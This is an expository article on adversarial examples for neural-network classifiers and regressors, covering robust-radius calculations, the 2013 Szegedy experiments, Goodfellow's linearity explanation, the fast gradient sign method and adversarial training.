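# Adversarial examples, smoothness in regression and decision boundaries in classification

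## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer, even though the right answer has not changed. The usual examples are photographs. A network that correctly labelled a picture "panda" labels it "wombat" after its pixels are changed in a carefully chosen pattern, by amounts too small to see. Petersen and Zech (2025) open their chapter on the subject in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* with the panda and wombat.

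Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) extended the finding to deep networks. Unlike a spammer's edits, its changes to images were close to invisible, and they caused errors in some of the best image classifiers of the time.

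### Scores and answers

A neural network computes a score function f. Its input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and its output is one or more real numbers. f combines weighted sums and simple continuous operations, so it is continuous, which means a small enough change in x makes only a small change in f(x).

A regressor outputs the value f(x), such as a steering angle or the price of a house, while a classifier outputs a label. With two classes, the label is the sign of f(x). With more than two, the network computes a score f_k(x) for each class k, and the label is the class with the largest score, written g(x) = argmax_k f_k(x) in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018). The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches, which for two classes is the set where f(x) =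 0.

A classifier that takes the sign of f discards the magnitude of the score. If a perturbation lowers the score from 4 to 0.1, a regressor's output changes by 3.9 but the classifier's label stays the same. Lowering the score further, from 0.1 to −0.1, flips the label even though the regressor's output changes by only 0.2.

So "wrong answer" needs a separate definition for each kind of model. For classifiers, Petersen and Zech assume a ground-truth classifier that represents how a human would label any input, with an extra value for inputs that show nothing relevant, such as pure noise. An input x′ is then an adversarial example to x if it lies within a stated distance of x, both points have the same true label, and the trained classifier is right at x and wrong at x′.

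Regression has no equally clear definition. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, point out that a classifier's label should not change at all under a small perturbation, whereas a regressor's output has to change somewhat whenever the input does, so someone must decide how much change is too much. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) sets a threshold θ and counts an attack as successful if it changes the output by at least θ. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) uses no threshold, on the grounds that regression has no natural margins, and takes the nearby input that produces the largest deviation. Nguyen and Raff measure the squared error against the original true value, which assumes that the perturbation leaves the true value unchanged. They concede that this assumption is not strictly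 correct.

### Loss, gradient and budget

An attacker uses the loss to choose a direction in which to change the input. The loss is a number that is small when the model's answer is good and large when it is bad. It is usually the squared error for a regressor and the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label for a classifier. The gradient of the loss is the list of its rates of change, one for each variable. In training, the variables are the network's weights, which are adjusted to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how to change each pixel to make the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method uses this gradient to construct an attack in a single step.

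An attack also needs a limit, since anyone can change a label by replacing the whole picture. Write r for the perturbation, so that the new input is x + r. Two measures of its size recur throughout the literature:

- the ℓ2 norm, ‖r‖₂, is ordinary length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖r‖∞, is the largest change to any single coordinate.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. In an image of 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, because √784 is 28. Changing one pixel by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms, so this change is larger in the ℓ∞ norm but much smaller in the ℓ2 norm.

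The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that the perturbation may have. Such norms are convenient substitutes for a measure of what people notice. For very small ℓ∞ budgets, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) does give a principled justification. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to a perturbation if every change is smaller than the camera or file format can record.

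### The distance to a linear boundary

For one kind of score function a short calculation gives the smallest successful attack exactly. Let f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of each weight times its coordinate. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r:

f(x + r) = f(x) + w·r

To reach the boundary the attacker needs w·r = −f(x). How short can r be?

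In the ℓ2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits what a perturbation of given length can do: |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖r‖₂. Any r that reaches the boundary must therefore satisfy

‖r‖₂ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

and the perturbation r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂², which points straight along the weight vector, attains the bound.

In the ℓ∞ norm each coordinate can move by at most ‖r‖∞, so the score can change by at most ‖r‖∞ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is the ℓ1 norm of w, written ‖w‖₁. Hence

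‖r‖∞ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁

with equality when every coordinate moves by the same amount, each in the direction that pushes the score towards zero. Franceschi and colleagues prove both cases, together with the general rule behind them: if perturbations are measured in the ℓp norm, the weights enter through the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For example, let w = (3, 4), b = −8 and x = (3, 1). The score is 9 + 4 − 8 = 5, so the label is positive. The ℓ2 norm of w is 5 and its ℓ1 norm is 7.

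| Norm | Distance to the boundary | Perturbation that attains it | New input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5/5 = 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (2.4, 0.2) |
| ℓ∞ | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (−0.71, −0.71) | (2.29, 0.29) |

Both new inputs have score zero, and a hair more perturbation turns the label negative.

The distance in the second column is the robust radius of x. Its numerator |f(x)| is the margin, the lead of the winning class in score units, and its denominator is the slope, the most the score can change per unit of input. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score from 5 to 50 and makes the function ten times as steep, but the boundary does not move and the robust radius is still 1. A regressor built on the same f would become ten times as sensitive, because the same ℓ2 step of length 1 would shift its output by 50 instead of 5.

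A perturbed input that crosses the model's boundary is an adversarial example only if its true label has not changed. Petersen and Zech show that when the model and the truth are both linear classifiers, an adversarial example exists whenever x lies closer to the model's boundary than to the true one. If the two boundaries are not parallel, an adversarial example can exist even when x lies further from the model's boundary.

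With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to the difference between the winning score and each other class's score, and the robust radius is the distance to the nearest of the resulting boundaries. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses the formula this way in a proof. Networks with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, are piecewise linear. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that the linear formula stays exact for such a network as long as the decision boundary is nearer to x than the edge of the piece that contains x. Beyond that edge a different linear function applies, so the formula is only a guess and an attacker has to search numerically.

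### The 2013 experiments

Szegedy and colleagues set up the search as a minimisation problem. They start with an image x, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l that the attacker chooses. They then look for the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 norm such that the network gives x + r the label l and every pixel of x + r lies between 0 and 1.

That problem is hard to solve exactly, because a label jumps from one value to another and offers no gradient to follow. They replaced it with a smooth one: minimise

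c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

with the pixels confined to the same range. The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the network comes to favour the label l. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two, and a line search over c looks for a solution that does carry the wrong label. For the minimisation itself they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that works from gradients and keeps each variable within fixed limits. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) the method would find the true minimum. A deep network's loss is not convex, so each example it finds only puts an upper limit on the robust radius, and a closer one may exist.

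"Intriguing properties of neural networks" first tests adversarial examples on AlexNet, the network that had transformed image recognition in 2012. It presents slightly altered copies of photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. AlexNet labelled every altered copy shown as "ostrich", and the paper stresses that the images were picked at random. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If that figure uses the same measure and pixel scale as the paper's other experiments, it amounts to less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

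The paper compares several models on MNIST, a dataset of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. It defines distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), which is the ℓ2 norm of the change divided by 28. It reports the average distortion that reduced each model's accuracy on its training images to 0%.

| Model | Test error on clean images | Average distortion for 0% accuracy |
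|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Depth seems to matter very little here. The linear model with weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) has more than four times the test error of the networks with hidden layers, yet it is fooled at about the same distortion. The linear model with very strong weight decay is the hardest to fool and also the least accurate. Shrinking all its weights and constants by a common factor could not have made it harder to fool, because that would not move any decision boundary. The penalty must also have changed the weights relative to one another.

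Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial distortion. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than the adversarial distortion, caused no errors in the two networks with hidden layers. At a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the adversarial level, a person can hardly read the digits, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

The linear formula accounts for most of this gap. Noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate typically changes a linear score by about σ‖w‖₂, because most of the individual contributions cancel. The noise vector has length about σ√d, and a perturbation of that length aimed along w would change the score by σ√d‖w‖₂. Aiming the perturbation therefore makes the change about √d times larger, which is a factor of 28 for MNIST. Franceschi and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, extend it to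 any classifier whose boundary is nearly flat close to the data, and find that it predicts the behaviour of large image networks fairly accurately.

### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether a network's weak spots are accidents of its training run. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. On the first half they trained network A, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and network B, with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. On the second half they trained network C, with the same layout as A. Each network's error on clean test images was about 2%. They then made adversarial versions of the test images for each network and fed them to the other two.

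| Images fed to the network | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
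| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Adversarial examples made for network A, with the smallest distortion that fools A, raise network C's error from about 2% to 5.9%, a real but modest effect. The two networks share no training images. Enlarging the perturbations in the same direction raises C's error to 43%, while random noise of the same size gives 2.7%. There is little reason to expect a perturbation that only just crosses A's decision boundary to cross C's as well, but the same direction raises error in both networks, and any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for that.

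### Rare pockets

The result seemed to conflict with the networks' accuracy. A model with 1.5% test error has evidently learned something general about digits, yet nearly every image had a misclassified one very close to it. Most people in the field had assumed that a network that classifies new images correctly would also do so for imperceptible variations on old ones.

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" in the space of inputs. In their account, the pockets are so rare that a test set almost never contains a point from one, yet they are dense, much as the rational numbers are dense among the reals, so one lies close to virtually every test image. Szegedy and colleagues added that they did not understand how often such points occur.

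Part of the guess must be right. Test accuracy is an average over images that arise naturally, while an attack looks for the nearest error however improbable, so a model can have high test accuracy and still be easy to attack. But the comparison with the rationals cannot hold literally. A network's score function is continuous, so every input with a non-zero margin sits inside a ball, perhaps a tiny one, in which all inputs get the same label. The difficulty of finding adversarial examples by random sampling also does not show that they are scattered in small pockets, since a single flat boundary close to x is just as hard to hit with noise in 784 dimensions. Transfer is even harder to explain this way, because it is not obvious why two networks trained on different images should have their pockets in the same places. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the picture outright, reporting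 that the errors fill broad, connected stretches along a direction.

Szegedy and colleagues described the functions that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". They bounded how fast each layer of AlexNet can change and noted that small enough bounds would rule out adversarial examples. On that view, the remedy is a function that changes slowly. This is the only remedy for a regressor, because its answer is the function's value. A classifier can also be protected by a decision boundary far from the data, even if its function is steep. For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, and flattening the function by rescaling it leaves this distance unchanged.

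## The linear explanation of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy

A year after the first experiments, Goodfellow and Szegedy, joined by Jonathon Shlens, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, which never change abruptly. Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues had previously suspected the opposite, that networks learn functions that change too abruptly.

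### How small changes add up

The argument begins with the linear calculation for the ℓ∞ norm. Under a budget of ε, the perturbation that raises a linear score most is η = ε sign(w), which moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the input has n coordinates and the average size of a weight is m, the total change is

w·η = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

The budget ε stays the same however many coordinates there are, but the change in the score grows in proportion to n.

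A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so n = 150,528. Let ε be 0.007 and let every weight have size m = 0.01. Changing one coordinate by ε moves the score by only 0.00007, but 150,528 changes that all move the score in the same direction add up to about 10.5. If the attacker chooses the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change in the score is εm√n, or about 0.027. On a 784-pixel MNIST digit, with the same ε and weight size, changes that all move the score in the same direction add up to only 0.055.

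A regressor with this score function would be wrong by 10.5. A classifier's label flips only if the change exceeds the margin. If the score starts at 5, the attack lowers it to −5.5, and a model that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function goes from 99.3% confidence in the right class to 99.6% confidence in the wrong one. An input with a margin of 20 keeps its label. The formula εmn omits the margin, which may also grow with n.

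Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds only to the component of the input that lines up with its weights, so a faint pattern that matches the weights can affect the output more than a much stronger one that does not, such as the visible content of a photograph.

### Networks built to be nearly linear

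Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a calculation about linear models should apply to deep networks because engineers design these networks to behave in largely linear ways. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and so are networks of maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions. Goodfellow and colleagues also included LSTMs, a design for processing sequences, among the networks built to behave this way. Older networks used sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response flattens out at both ends, but engineers tune such networks carefully so that the units operate mostly in the nearly straight middle part.

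All these choices make training easier. Training follows the gradient, and where a unit's response is flat, the gradient almost vanishes, so the weights feeding that unit hardly change. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks designed this way are too linear to resist perturbations calculated by treating them as linear.

They looked for this linearity in a maxout network trained on MNIST. They moved an image of a 4 back and forth along an adversarial direction and plotted the network's ten class scores against the distance moved. The scores followed visibly straight segments. The network gave the correct label only in a narrow range around the original image, and farther away, the wrong labels stayed the same over long stretches. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for the data-science site KDnuggets, Goodfellow shows the same behaviour with a photograph of a car,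 moved by between −10 and 10 times an adversarial perturbation. The scores are linear far from the original photograph, and the predictions become extreme.

Plots along one line for one image are weak evidence about networks in general. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported that adversarial directions cross more linear pieces than random directions do.

### The fast gradient sign method

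If a network is nearly linear around x, its gradient at x is enough to construct an attack. Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss, where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct answer, and write g for the gradient of J with respect to x. For a small perturbation η,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·g

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker only has to maximise η·g. Coordinate i contributes ηᵢgᵢ, which can be at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Therefore

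η = ε sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method.

For example, if g = (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.08. The third coordinate moves as far as the second, though it has a fifth of the effect, because an ℓ∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, so leaving one unchanged doesn't allow a larger change in another. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step for the same linearised loss is εg/‖g‖₂, which changes the influential coordinates most. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Kurakin and colleagues named this variant the fast gradient L2 method.

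Goodfellow and colleagues say they linearise the loss around the current value of θ, which is confusing because the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used software package for such attacks, linearises the loss around the input x, as in the derivation above.

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient, which backpropagation (the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network) provides in a single backward pass. The 2013 attack needed a new numerical optimisation for every image. The new method's speed made it practical to attack whole test sets and to generate new adversarial examples continually during training. However, the method is cruder, because it always takes one step of size ε, whether or not that changes the label, while the 2013 attack searched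 for the smallest perturbation that would change it.

### The panda and the error rates

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an image network trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs, classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After one fast gradient sign step with ε = 0.007, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. It classified the perturbation alone, which looks like coloured static, as a nematode with 8.2% confidence.

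In the units that GoogLeNet uses, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image. Goodfellow later explained that he and his co-authors altered the 32-bit numbers fed to the network, and that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. Saving this panda as an ordinary image file would therefore have erased the change. The example shows that the network's label depends on differences too fine for the image format to record, but it does not demonstrate a practical security threat.

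On whole test sets, Goodfellow and colleagues found high error rates.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error after the attack | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A shallow softmax classifier computes one linear score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The version used here had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 per coordinate, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Rotating the input by a small angle towards the gradient also reliably produced adversarial examples.

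Some of these budgets allow visible changes. On MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.25 is about four times the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed to reduce their small networks' accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that each pixel essentially encodes ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an ℓ2 norm of 7. In his slides for a Berkeley lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) shows a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 3.96 that changes the true class of an example and remarks that attacks typically use 7. Whether a perturbation changes what a person sees evidently depends heavily on its direction as well as its norm.

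For ImageNet, the 2014 paper gives the panda example but no error rate. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites a later finding by Kurakin and colleagues that the fast gradient sign method produced errors on about 63–69% of images for ε from 2 to 32, apparently on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. That failure rate is serious, but well below the near-total failure of the MNIST classifiers.

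Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple attack as evidence for their explanation. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because the attack only requires the loss to rise enough over a distance of ε in one direction, and the loss can do that without being close to linear.

### Logistic regression, where the attack is exact

The method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed with ε = 0.25. The perturbation used the same pattern of signs for every image, reversed according to the true class, and to a human observer the pattern had no recognisable connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7. A simple model that fits its task well can therefore fail almost completely on perturbed images, even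 though it is neither deep nor irregular.

The same model shows what happens when training takes the attack into account. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and let the model give the positive class the probability σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The training loss for one example is

ζ(−y(w·x + b)), with ζ(z) = log(1 + e^z)

ζ is the softplus function. It is close to 0 when z is very negative and close to z when z is large and positive, and it rises throughout. To raise the loss, the attacker must therefore lower y(w·x + b), the score counted in favour of the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is a positive number times −yw, so the fast gradient sign step is η = −εy sign(w). Substituting x + η for x gives

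−y(w·x + b − εy‖w‖₁) = ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)

because y² = 1. Training on the worst perturbation of each example therefore means minimising the average of

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The formula printed in the 2014 paper is ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is correct only for y = 1. For y = −1, it subtracts ε‖w‖₁ instead of adding it, so the perturbation lowers the loss. The error comes from giving the sign of the gradient as −sign(w), which also holds only for y = 1.

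The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss for some constant λ. But ε‖w‖₁ is inside ζ, so its effect depends on the margin y(w·x + b).

| s | Loss on the clean input | Loss after the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.313 | 0.265 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00034 | 0.0003 |

Once the model classifies an example with a large margin, the attack adds almost nothing to the loss, and the resulting penalty on the weights fades. Weight decay adds λ‖w‖₁ in all three rows. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore regard weight decay as more pessimistic than adversarial training, because it keeps penalising the weights when the margin is already good. They warn that the penalty from adversarial training does not always fade, since a model too simple to fit its data will never reach large margins, and adversarial training will make its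 fit worse.

In the ℓ∞ norm, the robust radius of a correctly classified input is s/‖w‖₁, so s exceeds the penalty ε‖w‖₁ exactly when the robust radius exceeds ε. Multiplying w and b by ten makes the score function steeper without moving the decision boundary. If every training example has a robust radius above ε, this lowers the adversarial loss, because ε‖w‖₁ − s becomes ten times more negative. Weight decay penalises the steeper function.

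In the formula, each weight wᵢ adds ε|wᵢ| inside the softplus, however useful its feature is. If the feature's average contribution in favour of the correct class is smaller than that, training shrinks the weight towards zero. In *Adversarial Learning and Explainability in Structured Datasets*, Chalasani, Jha and colleagues (2018) observed this effect in logistic regression, where adversarial training shrank the weights of weakly predictive and non-predictive features more efficiently than ordinary training did.

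With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the damage from a perturbation even more. It treats each class's score as if an attacker could perturb it separately, although a single perturbation usually cannot align with every class's weights at once. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect of this overestimate when they trained maxout networks on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 weight decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer was too large and left the network with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but did not improve accuracy on new images.

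In his 2016 slides, Goodfellow describes adversarial training of a linear model as "very similar to weight decay" and less useful than for a neural network, because a linear model cannot learn a step function, which is flat around the training examples and changes only between them.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Szegedy and colleagues had found that images altered to fool one network also raised the error of others, and that enlarging the perturbation in the same direction raised it further. In the linear account, this happens because a perturbation needs only enough length and a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, and a direction that works for one model or image has a good chance of working for another.

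Suppose an attacker moves an input a distance t, in the ℓ2 norm, straight towards the boundary of a linear classifier A, and the result is then given to a second linear classifier C. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The step lowers C's score by ρ times as much as a step of the same length straight towards C's boundary. C's label therefore flips when t exceeds R/ρ, where R is the input's robust radius under C. With ρ = 0.6, a perturbation just long enough to fool A will usually fail on C, but one about 1.7 times as long will succeed if the two robust radii are equal. For random noise in 784 dimensions, the cosine between the noise and C's weight vector is typically about 1/28 in size, so enlarging the noise moderately does not help. The 2013 transfer results follow this pattern.

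Goodfellow and colleagues sought to explain why separately trained networks have similar weights and often assign the same wrong class. They hypothesised that networks trained with current methods all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same training set. A learning algorithm that generalises will find roughly the same linear weights from different samples of the data, so the directions that cause the resulting models to misclassify inputs will also be roughly the same.

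To test the hypothesis, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to two other models. The first was a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear apart from the final conversion to probabilities. The second was a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which assigns high probability to a class only near that class's template. If shared linearity explains the shared mistakes, the softmax classifier should agree with the maxout network more often than the RBF network does.

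| Comparison | Same class as the maxout network, over all the maxout network's mistakes | Same class, where both models were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The second column of percentages is the fairer comparison, because the first depends heavily on how often each model makes mistakes. The softmax classifier agrees with the maxout network much more often than the RBF network does, as the hypothesis predicts. But the RBF network's agreement is also high for a model chosen because it is not linear. It matched the softmax classifier's class 53.6% of the time, from which Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the RBF network has a strong linear component too. That may be so, but the figures could also arise because some digits resemble others, so that even very different models confuse them in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues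 say explicitly that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes but not all of them.

### Noise, ensembles, generative models and RBF networks

If linearity causes adversarial examples, remedies that leave a model nearly linear should fail. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several such remedies on MNIST, attacking each model with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25.

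| Model | Error after the attack |
|---|---|
| Maxout network, ordinary training | 89.4% |
| Maxout network trained with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel | 86.2% |
| Maxout network trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε on each pixel | 90.4% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | 97.5% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% |

Training with noise hardly helped, and both noise-trained networks were still more than 97% confident in their mistakes. The linear explanation predicts this, because random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction. Most noisy copies barely change the loss, and many lower it, so training includes almost no examples of the damage that an aligned perturbation of the same size can do.

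Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used an ensemble of twelve networks to test whether adversarial examples come from peculiarities of individual networks, which averaging should cancel out. Each network had different random starting weights and different random choices during training. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on perturbations calculated from the whole ensemble and 87.9% on perturbations calculated from a single member. The second result is stronger evidence against that explanation, because perturbations calculated from one network still fooled the average of all twelve.

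Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether generative training protects a classifier from adversarial examples. A generative model learns what the data look like as well as how to label them, so it might recognise a perturbed image as unusual, or the extra task might constrain it enough to prevent such errors. They chose the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM) because the generative model classifies images itself and they could still compute its gradient. The attack raised its error rate from 0.88% on clean digits to 97.5%. They conclude that being generative is not sufficient protection, though some other form of generative training might still help.

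RBF networks are the exception they were looking for. A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the attacked images, but its average confidence when wrong was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Its confidence falls with distance from the templates, whereas a linear score keeps growing. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call RBF networks "naturally immune", in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. This is a weaker property than labelling attacked images correctly, and it helps only if whoever uses the model can refuse to act on an uncertain answer.

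RBF units also generalise poorly, because a template does not match even a modestly transformed version of the same object. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine linear and RBF units in deeper networks with quadratic terms. Every version with enough quadratic inhibition to resist the attack had high error even on its training set.

### Confident answers to noise

A linear score grows without limit as an input moves away from the boundary, so a nearly linear classifier should also be confident about inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues call such inputs "rubbish class examples". They tested classifiers on 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise in 784 dimensions and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

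The maxout network made such an error on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Replacing its softmax output, whose probabilities must add up to one, with an independent yes-or-no output for each digit reduced the error rate to 68%. A shallow softmax classifier made errors on 59.8% of the samples, so these errors do not require a deep network. The RBF network made no errors. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network classified 93.4% of 1,000 noise samples as objects.

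Of the noise samples it mistook for digits, the MNIST network classified 45.3% as 5s and none as 8s. Of those it mistook for objects, the CIFAR-10 network classified 49.7% as frogs and none as aeroplanes. A single gradient step still made the CIFAR-10 network classify noise as a chosen class 75.3% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 24.7% for aeroplanes, the hardest class, to 100% for frogs and trucks.

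These noise samples support the claim about linearity, because the models built from linear parts failed on them and the RBF network did not. They are not adversarial examples, though, since they have no correct class and are not close to any real image. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network to reject Gaussian noise with no errors and no loss of accuracy on clean digits, but one fast gradient sign step applied to the noise still fooled it.

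### Training on the attack

Despite these failures, Goodfellow and colleagues thought the criticism of deep networks somewhat misguided. A network with a large enough hidden layer can approximate essentially any continuous function. Unlike a linear model, it can therefore be constant around each training example and still give different answers to different examples, although ordinary training does not require it to do so.

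They asked for it by changing the loss:

αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(g), y)

where g is again the gradient of J with respect to x. With α = 0.5, the only value they tried, each example counts half in its clean form and half in its attacked form. The training program recomputes the perturbation as the weights change, so the network always faces attacks on its current version.

Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network misclassified an example, its confidence was still high, averaging 81.4%. It was also partly protected against examples made for the original network, which caused 19.6% error. Examples made for the trained network caused 40.9% error in the original.

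Adversarial training also improved accuracy on clean digits, reducing test error from 0.94% to 0.84% in the first experiment. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and chose when to stop training by its error on adversarial examples made from validation images. Over five runs, the larger network averaged a test error of 0.782%, compared with 1.14% without adversarial training, when it overfitted slightly. The average was the best reported result for models that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

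They also tried perturbing the hidden layers, which Szegedy and colleagues had found to work best in a sigmoid network. In networks whose units have no upper limit, training made the hidden values so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered, so it was usually better to perturb the input. They also noted that the sign function is flat except at zero, where it jumps, so the gradient used in training carries no information about how the attack will change when the weights do. Attacks based on small rotations avoid this problem, but they improved clean accuracy much less.

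The 17.9% error comes from the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, so it is a lower limit on the error a stronger attack could cause. In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) discourage using the fast gradient sign method for attack or defence, because it works well only if the gradient at one point predicts the network's behaviour throughout the surrounding region.

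### What the paper claims

Goodfellow and colleagues make three claims, of which the best supported is that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces "is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". Their dot-product calculation shows how this can happen, and their test with 3s and 7s confirms it in an ordinary linear classifier. At least some adversarial examples can therefore be explained without extreme nonlinearity.

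They also claim that linearity is the primary cause of vulnerability in neural networks. This empirical claim about deep models rests on the success of the one-step attack, the straight segments in the score plots, the agreement between maxout and softmax classifiers, and the failure of the other remedies. All of these fit the explanation, but none measures how much of a deep network's vulnerability comes from linearity. In his KDnuggets post, Goodfellow writes more cautiously that excessive linearity explains "many of the mistakes".

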